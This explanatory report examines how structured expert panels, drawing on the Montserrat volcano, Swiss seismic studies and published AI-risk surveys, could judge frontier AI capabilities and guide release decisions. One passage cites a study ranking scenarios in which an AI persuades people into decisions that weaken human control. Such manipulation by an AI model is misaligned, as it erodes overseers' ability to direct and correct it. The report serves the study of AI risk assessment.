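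Developers sometimes decide whether to release a model before the panel meets. Evidence of this is mostly outside the elicitation record, in launch plans, customer contracts and minutes of meetings. If a developer had promised customers the model for 14 October and received the final estimates on 13 October, the auditor should ask what it would have done about a pooled chance of 26%, and whether anyone had built the stronger safeguards. The auditor can also compare the pooled chances with the developer's decisions over several releases. If the developer always finds a reason to set aside inconvenient results, it is not really using the panel's estimates to make its decisions.

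The Swiss managers' refusal to question the source teams again was a milder case. Their plan assumed that the source models would hardly matter, and they largely kept to it after learning otherwise. They may have acted in good faith, but an auditor comparing the plan with the later evidence would have noticed the problem.

### Named experts and secret evidence

Nuclear safety practice moved away from anonymity for experts. Experts in NUREG-1150 could remain completely anonymous if they wished. In a later study of accident consequences, the NRC and the European Commission expected the 16 experts to accept being identified with their estimates and reasons if necessary, such as for a peer review. NUREG-1563 went further and recommended choosing experts willing to be named publicly with their judgments.

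Publishing experts' names lets readers check their interests and notice if they have said something different elsewhere. It also gives experts a reason to prepare properly. But people may be less candid if their names are public, and employees such as Expert A have the most to lose. Code letters do little to hide A's identity when the record also describes A as the only research engineer on the panel.

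Outside experts who help judge an AI system's capabilities should normally agree to be named with their estimates, as in NUREG-1563. For employees, the public version of the record could give only a combined result from several people, while the full version identifies each of them to the reviewer. Someone outside the company should keep the list of names. If the panel includes only one employee, a combined result can't conceal that person's estimate, so the developer should recruit more employees or tell that person beforehand that the estimate will be traceable.

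A record about biological weapons may contain details that nobody should publish, and even the invented record would reveal a company's research plans. The developer can keep a full version for reviewers and publish a shorter one that lists each omission and the reason for it. The decision rule, the number of experts, their estimates, the weights and the final decision are rarely dangerous to publish. If the developer also publishes a hash of the full record, a reviewer can confirm years later that nobody has altered the record.

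The Swiss dispute shows the harm of withholding too much. Scientists could not properly assess Klügel's criticism while the PEGASOS report was unavailable, and the project leaders' 2015 reply to ENSI was marked confidential. Readers with only one side's document could easily have formed the wrong impression.

### Who could read such a record today

Some outsiders already have the access they would need. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

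Such access can matter. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 staff survey, it needed material that Anthropic had not published. Assessors inside the company could also watch an elicitation take place, as ENSI's reviewers did. Their agreement would have to cover the panel's work, and they would need enough notice to comment before the panel gives its final estimates.

Regulators have less access to the details. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. They also commit to keeping supporting documentation for at least ten years. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model,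 and to send the state summaries of assessments about internal use. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

NUREG-1563 explains how to document expert judgment in far more detail than any of these rules. A regulator might therefore receive the panel's conclusion without the first estimates, the rejected candidates or the dropped calibration questions. Even an assessor with full access can read only what the developer wrote down.

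## Repeated elicitation in an emergency: the Montserrat volcano

The Swiss earthquake studies took years, and each ended in one set of results. On Montserrat, a small British territory in the Caribbean, scientists had to revise their estimates repeatedly while a volcano was erupting. The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. It destroyed Plymouth, the main town, and by 2014 the island's population had fallen from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. Within weeks of the first explosions, the scientists were pooling their judgments with Cooke's Classical Model. This was the first use of a formal elicitation procedure in a volcanic emergency, and the scientists kept using it for well over a decade.

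### The quarrel over Guadeloupe

Volcanologists in the eastern Caribbean had seen the authorities do both too little and too much. In 1902 an eruption on Martinique killed as many as 29,000 people, partly because political priorities had outweighed public concern. In 1976 a volcano on Guadeloupe showed signs of unrest, and the authorities, determined to avoid another Martinique, evacuated people for several months, but no major eruption followed.

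Meanwhile, the experts argued in public. At the end of August, one prominent volcanologist assured people that they could go back to work during the day. Two weeks later, an official scientific report ruled out any optimistic reading of the evidence. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes bitter recriminations afterwards and a serious loss of credibility for volcanology.

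In 1994 Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use the Classical Model in the next crisis, which began on Montserrat a year later. Aspinall helped run the procedure there and wrote or co-wrote several of the main assessments of it, so those assessments are an insider's accounts.

This kind of procedure gives officials a pooled estimate instead of a series of conflicting interviews, though experts can still disagree. On Montserrat each scientist answered semi-confidentially, which Aspinall thinks shielded them from pressure and kept publicity-seekers from dominating. It also gave a say to local technicians, some of whom had more direct experience of the eruption than the visiting scientists. In *Performance-based expert judgement*, Aspinall (2005) quotes an unnamed speaker who couldn't argue with a pooled figure, although it was "not the precise number I would have used".

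### A meeting, step by step

The scientists began a meeting by reviewing the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's daily monitoring data on earthquakes, gas and the swelling of the ground, along with computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. In December 1997, for example, anyone estimating how much longer the eruption would last could start from 167 comparable eruptions around the world, which had lasted five years on average. The Montserrat eruption went on much longer, and lava last reached the surface in February 2010. The group debated the evidence before anyone gave an estimate. If the estimates then differed widely, they could debate again and repeat the question.

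Participants also answered a few calibration questions that the organisers had written hurriedly in the first weeks of the crisis. The questions tested how people reasoned about volcanic hazards more than how much science they knew. For example, participants had to estimate what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and ash) had caused worldwide, and what a well-known evacuation had cost. More than 70 scientists and technicians took the test in the first ten years. Keeping the same questions saved time, because anyone who had answered them already had a score. But newcomers could have learned the answers from colleagues, and Aspinall concedes that calibration is harder to justify for volcanic hazards than in a field such as meteorology.

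The participants then estimated the chance of each event on a list of typically 10 to 30, usually over the following year. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, gives a typical question: given current conditions, what is the probability that the first significant development within the next year will be a return of lava to the surface? The pooled answer was 34.1%, with a range from 6.3% to 66.1%. Charts for the public usually omitted such ranges because Aspinall thought they made the picture too complicated.

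The analyst weighted the estimates by the calibration scores but made the weights less extreme. Under the ordinary formula, the best participant would have had 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Counting each calibration question as a third of a question cut that ratio to 27 to 1. On the invented AI panel, the same adjustment would raise Expert B's weight from zero to 16% and lower the pooled chance from 26% to 23%. Aspinall argues that milder weights are more acceptable to the people involved and represent the uncertainty more conservatively, because the pooled range then includes more of the extreme answers. Those reasons are fair, but a developer should choose the adjustment before anyone sees the scores.

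Next came the risk calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lava dome (a mound of thick lava over the vent) has a 20% chance of collapsing within a year. If it collapses, there is a 25% chance that the flow heads for a particular valley, and then a 2% chance that it reaches a particular house. Pyroclastic flows kill almost everyone in their path, so a person who never leaves that house has a risk of

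0.20 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

A computer repeated this kind of calculation many times, drawing different values from the experts' ranges and using census data to count the people in the affected areas. This produced a curve showing the chance of at least 10 deaths, at least 100 deaths, and so on.

The scientists published their results within a few weeks, as a summary of four or five pages and a much longer technical report. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the authorities particularly liked a chart comparing the individual risk in each area with the risks of everyday hazards and jobs. Another chart compared the chance of mass casualties under the existing evacuation zone and under a larger one, which showed decision-makers what they would gain by acting. An AI panel could usefully do the same by estimating a risk with and without stronger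 safeguards.

### Thirty meetings, and some assessments in a hurry

Scientists made the first full risk assessment in December 1997, six months after a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. The UK government appointed a Risk Assessment Panel, which Sparks (2009) describes as reporting every six months. In practice, the scientists updated their assessment whenever the volcano's activity changed significantly. The first four updates came in April and July 1998 and February and December 1999, three to ten months apart.

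A permanent Scientific Advisory Committee replaced the panel in 2003. It usually met every six months at first, but has met about once a year since its 21st meeting in November 2016. Its 30th meeting was in November 2025.

Aspinall and Wadge consider each scheduled assessment valid only until the next "significant event", because the experts' probabilities assume that conditions have not changed. While a very large dome was growing in 2002 and 2003, the scientists used extra elicitations to make quick decisions about public alert levels.

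The best-documented urgent assessment came in 2007. On 8 January, part of the dome collapsed and sent pyroclastic flows down the Belham Valley, towards inhabited areas. The committee had last reported the previous August. Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Modelling risk and risking models*, describe how the observatory asked the committee for an interim assessment in February. The committee estimated the risk to individuals in two zones and warned that the existing boundary had no "margin of safety", and the local disaster committee evacuated the nearer zone. A second interim assessment and a full meeting followed in March.

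By then the committee was using four computer models of pyroclastic flows instead of one, and the calculated risk had risen. Donovan and Oppenheimer attribute the increase to the better models, not to a change in the volcano. The scientists regarded it as a real increase, since they now understood the danger better. But anyone comparing the August and March figures might have concluded that the volcano had become more dangerous. The committee could have prevented this mistake by also running the new models on August's conditions.

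The committee's recent public statements are harder to compare because they use words instead of probabilities. In Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022), the incoming chair justified the exclusion zone by saying that the dome could collapse "with little or no warning". Three years later, the committee said that flows reaching the volcano's lower slopes were "highly unlikely to occur without warning signs", according to Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025). The two statements may refer to flows of different sizes, or the committee may have become more confident. Readers could tell which if the committee had given probabilities for the same question in both years.

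### How the forecasts scored

Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the committee's probabilities against what happened, using a measure from weather forecasting. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The skill score compares this with a baseline forecast:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline)

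Suppose the experts give a dome collapse a 10% chance, the baseline probability is 30%, and no collapse happens. The Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09, so the skill score is 0.89. If the dome does collapse, the Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.49, and the skill score is −0.65. A positive skill score means the experts forecast better than the baseline.

They beat it on 84 of the 110 forecasts, or 76%. Aspinall reports 61 successes on the 75 forecasts about events that could kill people. That is 81%, though both he and the later chapter with Wadge give 83%. The experts succeeded on 23 of the other 35 forecasts. The 14 failures on potentially deadly events included some important scenarios. On his slide, Aspinall adds only the word "cautious", which probably means the experts had overestimated these dangers.

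This is a good record, but how good depends on how hard the baseline was to beat. Aspinall and Wadge call the baseline "uninformed". If it had given every event a 50% chance, any forecast below 50% would have beaten it whenever the event didn't happen, and most dangerous events don't happen in a given year. A stricter baseline would have been a forecast that the next year would resemble the last. Many of the forecasts also concerned similar events at the same volcano, so they aren't 110 independent pieces of evidence. The count of successes doesn't show how much the forecasts beat the baseline by, or whether performance weighting helped, which would take a comparison with equal weights.

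Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the range of their scenarios. There was at least one near miss, however. The computer simulations in the August 2006 report left out flows that travelled more than about 6 kilometres. Early in 2007 the scientists judged that flows of 8 kilometres or more down the Belham Valley were important and added them.

The volcano killed no one between June 1997 and the publication of their chapter. The forecasts probably deserve some of the credit, because several later flows travelled further towards inhabited areas and could easily have hurt people if officials had not already restricted access, but much of the population had also left the island. The deaths in 1997 happened in an area that was already off limits, so a correct warning was not enough to prevent them.

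### What officials did with the advice

The Governor could order an evacuation after consulting the local government. But nobody had set a limit for acceptable volcanic risk, so no result from the committee automatically led to action. Aspinall and Wadge found that most decisions about the zones were consistent with the calculated risk, but few if any could be traced to specific advice. The observatory gave officials separate day-to-day guidance, and officials never formally told the committee why they had moved a boundary, so nobody can count how often they overrode the committee. The evacuation of February 2007 is the clearest case of officials following the committee's advice.

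Donovan and Oppenheimer interviewed 62 officials, scientists and residents. One UK official valued the committee's long-term view, because a director who watched the volcano every day might be more nervous. The committee was uneasy about how officials used its maps. It wrote that the lines on them were only "for very broad guidance", but officials needed to know exactly where to put the boundary. One resident complained that people in one house had to leave while their next-door neighbours could stay. After an evacuation that began in October 2002, a group of residents took the Governor to court.

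A developer that acts when the pooled probability reaches 20% will face the same complaint when it is 19%. The developer can at least state the threshold in advance and record its reasons for any departure from it, neither of which the Montserrat authorities did.

### Other volcanoes

Scientists have since used the Classical Model to estimate how far pyroclastic flows from Vesuvius might travel towards nearby communities. Vesuvius has not erupted since 1944, so nobody can score those estimates. More recently, *Kolumbo Volcano, Greece*, by Bevilacqua, de'Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, describes a 2023 workshop about an underwater volcano near Santorini and a follow-up workshop five months later.

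*Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (2022) tested whether experts could do this remotely during a crisis. The experts imagined an eruption among inhabited areas on the slopes of Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of Réunion, and made estimates that included how long lava would take to reach a critical location. The researchers found the remote format challenging but workable, and recommended preparing elicitations in advance as part of evacuation plans. The same advice suits AI developers, who may not have time to draft good questions when they urgently need a judgment about a model's capabilities.

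### Could an AI panel work this way?

The Montserrat scientists could keep repeating their assessments because they had a permanent committee, their questions stayed fairly stable, and they usually learned the outcomes within a year.

A permanent panel would be the easiest part of the Montserrat process to copy. Its members would need training only once, would build up scores from one release to the next, and could respond to an urgent request as the committee did in February 2007. Replacing a few members each year would reduce the risk that they all start to think alike. Independence would be harder to achieve, because an AI panel would depend on the developer for access to the model, even if an outside body appointed some of its members. The UK government appointed the Montserrat committee, which was separate from the observatory and had no product to sell.

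Keeping the questions stable is more difficult. The volcano changed a great deal but was still the same volcano, whereas a new AI model can differ from the last one in ways that nobody has thought to ask about. A panel can still answer the same question about every version, such as how many of 100 novices would complete a given laboratory procedure. A rise from 12 to 30 is useful information, but the model's tools, its safeguards and the developer's thresholds may also have changed. A question can also stay the same for too long, as in Anthropic's April survey, which kept an old question after the company had adopted a new threshold.

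One solution is to have the panel repeat its estimate for the previous model when it assesses the new one. If the estimate for the old model has also risen, from 12 to 20, then only 10 of the 18 extra successes reflect the difference between the models. The other 8 come from new evidence, new panelists or a change of mind. A developer should also adopt the committee's rule that an assessment expires at the next significant event. For an AI model, such an event could be a better set of tools or a newly discovered way around its safeguards, even if the model stays the same.

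Some outcomes would be known soon enough to score the panel's forecasts. A developer that released six models a year and asked ten short-term questions about each, perhaps on the results of unpublished tests or small trials, would have 60 forecasts to score annually. Many of the answers would be related, but they could still show whether the panel's forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

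However, precautions can make AI forecasts harder to score than volcano forecasts. Scientists on Montserrat could score their forecast of a pyroclastic flow even if the valley had been evacuated, because evacuation doesn't stop the flow. Stronger safeguards on an AI model can prevent the attack being forecast. The panel should therefore forecast what the model can do in tests with the safeguards off, separately from whether anyone will cause harm with it.

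The Montserrat scientists had no outcomes against which to check their judgments about the worst eruptions either. In 1997 they considered one about 100 times as intense as the largest so far, although the island had no record of anything like it. Worldwide, an eruption of that size happened about once in 25 years among some 1,500 volcanoes, or about once in 37,500 years per volcano. Many of the scientists thought Soufrière Hills was the wrong type of volcano for such an eruption, but nobody called it impossible. Their success in forecasting ordinary dome collapses could not show whether they had judged the chance of this larger eruption correctly. An AI panel would have even less evidence, because there is no comparable count of past catastrophes among AI models.

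## Expert panels already run on AI risk

Several research groups have asked panels of experts to give numerical estimates of what AI can do or how much harm it might cause. Their questions covered ransomware, epidemics, broad categories of AI risk, and adult reading and arithmetic tests. None of these panels decided whether a developer could release a model, but they faced many of the problems that such a panel would.

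### From test scores to ransomware losses

The study closest to a capability call comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much more damage criminals would do with a model that reaches a given score on a hacking test. They modelled nine kinds of attack and had a human panel assess one of them, ransomware attacks in which fairly skilled groups encrypt a small business's files and threaten to publish stolen data.

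In their model, yearly damage depends on the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack. The chance of success is the product of the chances that each step, such as getting into the network, works if the previous one did. The researchers first estimated these values for a world without useful AI, mostly from incident data and case studies, and had a cybersecurity expert review them.

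The panel then estimated how AI would change them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real security flaws). For each factor, the experts imagined criminals with unrestricted access to an AI that could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert made about 50 estimates per round. Each estimate used IDEA's four-part question, so an expert had to supply about 200 numbers per round, with reasons. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds.

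Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Nine is a reasonable size for a panel, but the 34 who did not take part may have had different views.

### One factor, worked through

The number of attacks that each group attempts shows how an expert's answers enter the total. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without AI there are 50 groups, each attempts 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The yearly damage is

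50 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million

An expert now considers an AI that can solve the third BountyBench task. The expert gives 19 as the lowest plausible number of attacks per group, 57 as the highest, and 30 as the best guess, and is 80% confident that the true number is between 19 and 57.

Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the most likely value and fit a curve called a PERT distribution. It has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. A computer searches for the a and b that best match the expert's range. Here they are about 10 and 90, if the 20% outside the range is split evenly between the two sides. The mean is

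(a + 4m + b) / 6 = (10 + 4 × 30 + 90) / 6 = 36.7

The mean is higher than the best guess because the curve extends further above that guess than below it. If nothing else changes, the yearly damage rises to $18.3 million.

The experts in the study also estimated the other factors. The computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. This gives an equally weighted linear pool that keeps each expert's answers together. Keeping them together is sensible because an expert who expects many more attacks may also expect fewer of them to succeed.

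It also gives a lot of influence to anyone with very high estimates. If eight experts had a mean of 36.7 attacks, adding a ninth with a mean of 367 would double the panel's mean. Something similar seems to have happened in the real study, where the mean total damage was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. A developer that acted on the mean would be responding largely to the extreme cases. That may be right for a dangerous capability, but the developer should make that choice deliberately.

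### What the ransomware panel's answers reveal

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it. In the example above, that would mean groups with AI attempting about 7 attacks a year instead of 20. Criminals might choose fewer and better targets, but an analyst should ask whether the expert meant that. Another expert gave the same estimates for all five tasks, as if the AI's capability made no difference.

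The researchers also checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide their ranges were and how far their best guesses were from the group's mean. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. An expert with a correlation of 0.08 was about as confident when far from the group's mean as when close to it.

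That could be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to stay confident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth. Calibration questions would be a better check, and they should be easier to find for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a panel on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident data, while one on biological weapons has to reason about attacks that have never happened.

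Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue for publishing them anyway because readers can see exactly where experts disagree. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds another good argument for publishing numbers. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, everyone can see that something is wrong with the model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong.

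This study would give an auditor the baseline figures, the experts' reasons, the rule for combining estimates, and the number of people who declined the invitation. A developer could also look up a new model's test score without reconvening the panel. But the two tests don't cover some skills an attacker needs, such as tricking employees, and the scale can't distinguish between models once they can solve the hardest task. Someone would also have to decide how much extra damage is acceptable.

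### A capability that arrived early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had achieved certain results by early 2026.

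The median expert put the risk at 0.3% with no assumption about AI capabilities, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate about as much. The generalists' answers were similar to the experts'.

These two figures also limit how likely an expert could have thought the test result was. If p is the chance of AI matching the virologists by early 2026, then an expert who gave both figures must believe that

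0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × (risk if AI doesn't match them)

The last term can't be negative, so p is at most 20%. That fits what the participants said about timing. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030.

Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Models had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The virology result serves as an unplanned calibration question, and most of the panel, including the generalists, missed its date by at least five years. This is only one question, but it adds to the evidence that people who know a field well can be slow to notice what AI can do in it.

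We can't infer from the conditional forecast that the panel now believes the risk is 1.5%. When experts imagined a model that could match top virologists, they probably imagined one with many other abilities as well. Seeing a real model do it might convince them that the test is easier than they had thought, which would lower their estimate, or that AI is progressing faster than they had thought, which would raise it. In the later study of the laboratory trial, forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, even though models had already passed the virology test. They were mostly different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason not to treat conditional forecasts as commitments.

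A developer that wants to use such forecasts should go back to the panel as soon as the condition is met. If the experts no longer accept their earlier figure, they should explain why. Otherwise, each result may seem important only until a model achieves it.

The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. A developer controls only its own models, so it can't claim the full reduction while DNA companies remain free to skip the checks.

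An auditor would like the main question because it specifies a date and a number of deaths. The summary's chart gives a 95% confidence interval around each median, which shows how precisely the study estimated that median. Readers could easily mistake the interval for the range of the experts' opinions or for the experts' own uncertainty.

The study's panel judged how much a capability would matter, and a test showed that a model had it. This division of labour works well when a test exists. No test settles whether a model has reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing scarce experts, so a panel would also have to judge whether the model had the capability.

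### Why a ranking of risks is not a judgment on a model

The largest of these panels rated whole categories of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The study is often called the MIT Delphi study because it used the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which include fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

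For each category, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. Experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per category ranged from 34 to 163.

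Dangerous capabilities had the highest average estimated chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%, and 18 of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. With precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and every category stayed above 5%.

A developer can't use these figures to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The experts were judging all the AI in the world over five years, including models that nobody had built yet. They had no test results for a specific model and didn't consider its safeguards. The ranking is the same whether a developer's new model can design a pathogen or can barely answer questions about viruses.

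The ranking also depends on how the researchers drew the categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from states building autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot. If Saeri and colleagues had split it in two, each half might have ranked much lower, even though the danger was the same. The top five scores were also very close, with three categories tied for first at an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and the fifth at 3.44.

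The study can help a developer decide which capabilities to write thresholds for, or which subjects to put before a panel. It might also stop a developer from ignoring a risk that most experts take seriously. But a developer would be misusing the study if it cited a risk's low ranking as evidence about its own model.

The study's strengths as a record are that its data are public and that participants saw the written comments and histograms of the ratings between rounds. But to save time, the researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers in the later rounds, so an auditor can't tell whether someone who kept an answer had reconsidered it.

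Another weakness is how the study handles conflicts of interest. Some participants may have held jobs with a stake in AI development or regulation. Saeri and colleagues argue that keeping answers anonymous and reporting only group results limits the influence of individual interests. That is reasonable for a panel of 272, where one person has little effect, but on a panel of nine it would prevent an auditor from checking whether participants with a stake in the answer gave different estimates.

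### Other panels, other numbers

The percentages in the MIT study also look high next to those of a newer panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round of a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts put the chance of such an event by 2031 at no more than about one in four.

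So one panel gave roughly the same probability to an event with 50 deaths as the other gave to a catastrophe from a single category of risk. This is partly because the MIT study's definition also counted intangible harms and didn't require a single event. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Anyone who quotes a percentage from an expert panel should include the question the panel was asked.

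The newer survey asked experts to assume different rates of AI progress. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. A developer could learn from this format, because much of the disagreement about AI risk is about how capable AI will become.

The same survey shows why exact wording matters. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, but it didn't count because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released the models.

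Experts can also disagree on how to rank even a few risks. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), participants ranked five scenarios in which an AI persuades people to make decisions that weaken human control. Every scenario received every rank from at least one participant, except for one that nobody ranked as the most dangerous. Readers would learn very little about what the experts thought from an average ranking.

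### Could AI pass a test for adults?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked experts directly about AI capabilities. In 2021, 11 computer scientists rated whether AI could answer 57 reading questions and 56 arithmetic questions from a test the OECD gives to adults. They had to imagine a team with a year and a million dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test.

The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that at least two thirds of the experts with a definite view agreed on 48 of the 57 reading questions. On arithmetic, they reached that level of agreement on only 18 of 56 questions, even after the OECD had added four specialists in mathematical reasoning. Five of the 15 experts had average ratings between 0 and 20%, meaning that AI could answer almost none of the questions, and four had averages between 80 and 100%.

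The overall result showed little of this. Going by the majority on each question, AI could answer 66% of the arithmetic questions. But according to the OECD, the average majority was only 62%, and a majority can't be smaller than half. Replacing a couple of the experts could have changed the answer to many of the questions.

The number of questions the experts agreed on also depended on how the OECD counted the same ratings. The figure of 18 comes from treating every rating as a plain yes or no and leaving out the "maybes". When the OECD gave less weight to hesitant answers, two thirds of the experts agreed on only 3 questions, or on 8 if a "maybe" counted as half a yes. The OECD published all three results and a table of each expert's ratings, so an outsider can check the results.

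Part of the problem was the scale, which ran from "No, AI cannot do it" at 0% to "Yes, AI can do it" at 100%. It was meant to capture both the expert's judgment and their confidence in one number, which makes the number hard to interpret, as with Anthropic's risk ratings. An expert who answers 50% may know the technology well and consider it borderline, or may have no idea.

The OECD rewrote the instructions for the four specialists because the first panel had also read the task in different ways. It gave them a description of the test and some sample questions, and asked them to describe a single system that could take the whole test. The specialists found the exercise clear but still disagreed. One gave mostly low ratings, one mostly high, and two were in between.

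When they talked, they found that they agreed about the technology. All four thought AI was close to passing and would probably get there within a year. Three had counted that year of progress in their ratings, while the fourth had rated what AI could do at the time. Anyone who saw only the ratings would have thought the panel was deeply divided. Anthropic's February question about what Opus 4.6 could do within three months, given better tools, could have caused the same confusion. It is safer to ask separately what a model can do today and what it will be able to do by a given date.

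### Why the OECD turned to tests

The OECD planned a modified Delphi process, in which experts would rate, discuss, and then have a chance to revise their ratings. Baret and colleagues report that nobody revised a rating, even though experts often said during the discussion how they would change theirs. As a result, some of the hundreds of ratings on file no longer matched what the experts believed. The organisers dropped the option to revise from later studies. A developer could avoid recording outdated ratings by collecting final estimates before anyone leaves the meeting, and by asking few enough questions that people are willing to answer them twice.

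Recruiting more people was also difficult. The OECD contacted about 170 experienced computer scientists for a larger survey on a science test for teenagers, and 18 completed it. Among those who had shown some interest, more than half of those offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-author credit.

The experts kept citing the results of existing AI tests to justify their ratings, so the OECD decided to use those tests directly. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the result, nine scales published in 2025. Each scale has five levels and covers a human ability such as language or social interaction. The scales still rely on expert judgment where there are no good tests. The OECD also planned to survey experts monthly, starting in 2026, about abilities that public tests don't measure.

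This was a sensible decision for the OECD, but developers whose models are too capable for the tests to measure still need expert judgment. The OECD's panel struggled even though it had the exact questions, so a panel asked whether a model can "significantly help" someone make a weapon would probably do worse unless somebody rewrote the question first.

### Do developers use these methods?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have publicly reported using Delphi, IDEA, SHELF or the Classical Model to decide whether to release a model. Some may have used these methods privately. Anthropic's staff surveys and expert ratings are probably the nearest published equivalent, but they lacked most of the steps that define these methods.

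*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers identify and quantify possible threats, "usually in consultation with domain experts". Such consultation could be anything from a phone call to a panel with several rounds of estimates, and an auditor would need to know which.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, shows how little a developer would have to add to its reports. It includes a sample paragraph for cases where comparing a model with people is impractical. In the sample, eight independent experts use a modified Delphi process to decide what test scores would be worrying. After three rounds, they agree that 45 to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. The panel is hypothetical, but a real one could usefully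 set cutoffs before a developer runs a test. The sample leaves out each expert's own cutoff before the group agreed, which is what an auditor would most want to see.

Anthropic recently made a judgment about AI capabilities that would have suited a panel even better. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on expected progress and overall acceleration, not on the observed capabilities of its current models. In August, it still judged that its models had not doubled the pace of progress.

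Acting before a capability is visible is cautious and may well be right, but the decision then depends on a forecast that no test of today's models can confirm. Anthropic could ask a panel for quantile estimates of the pace of progress over the next six months and publish them. Outsiders could then compare the estimates with what happened, and the panel would have a first score before the next decision.

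## Cost, speed and fit with model releases

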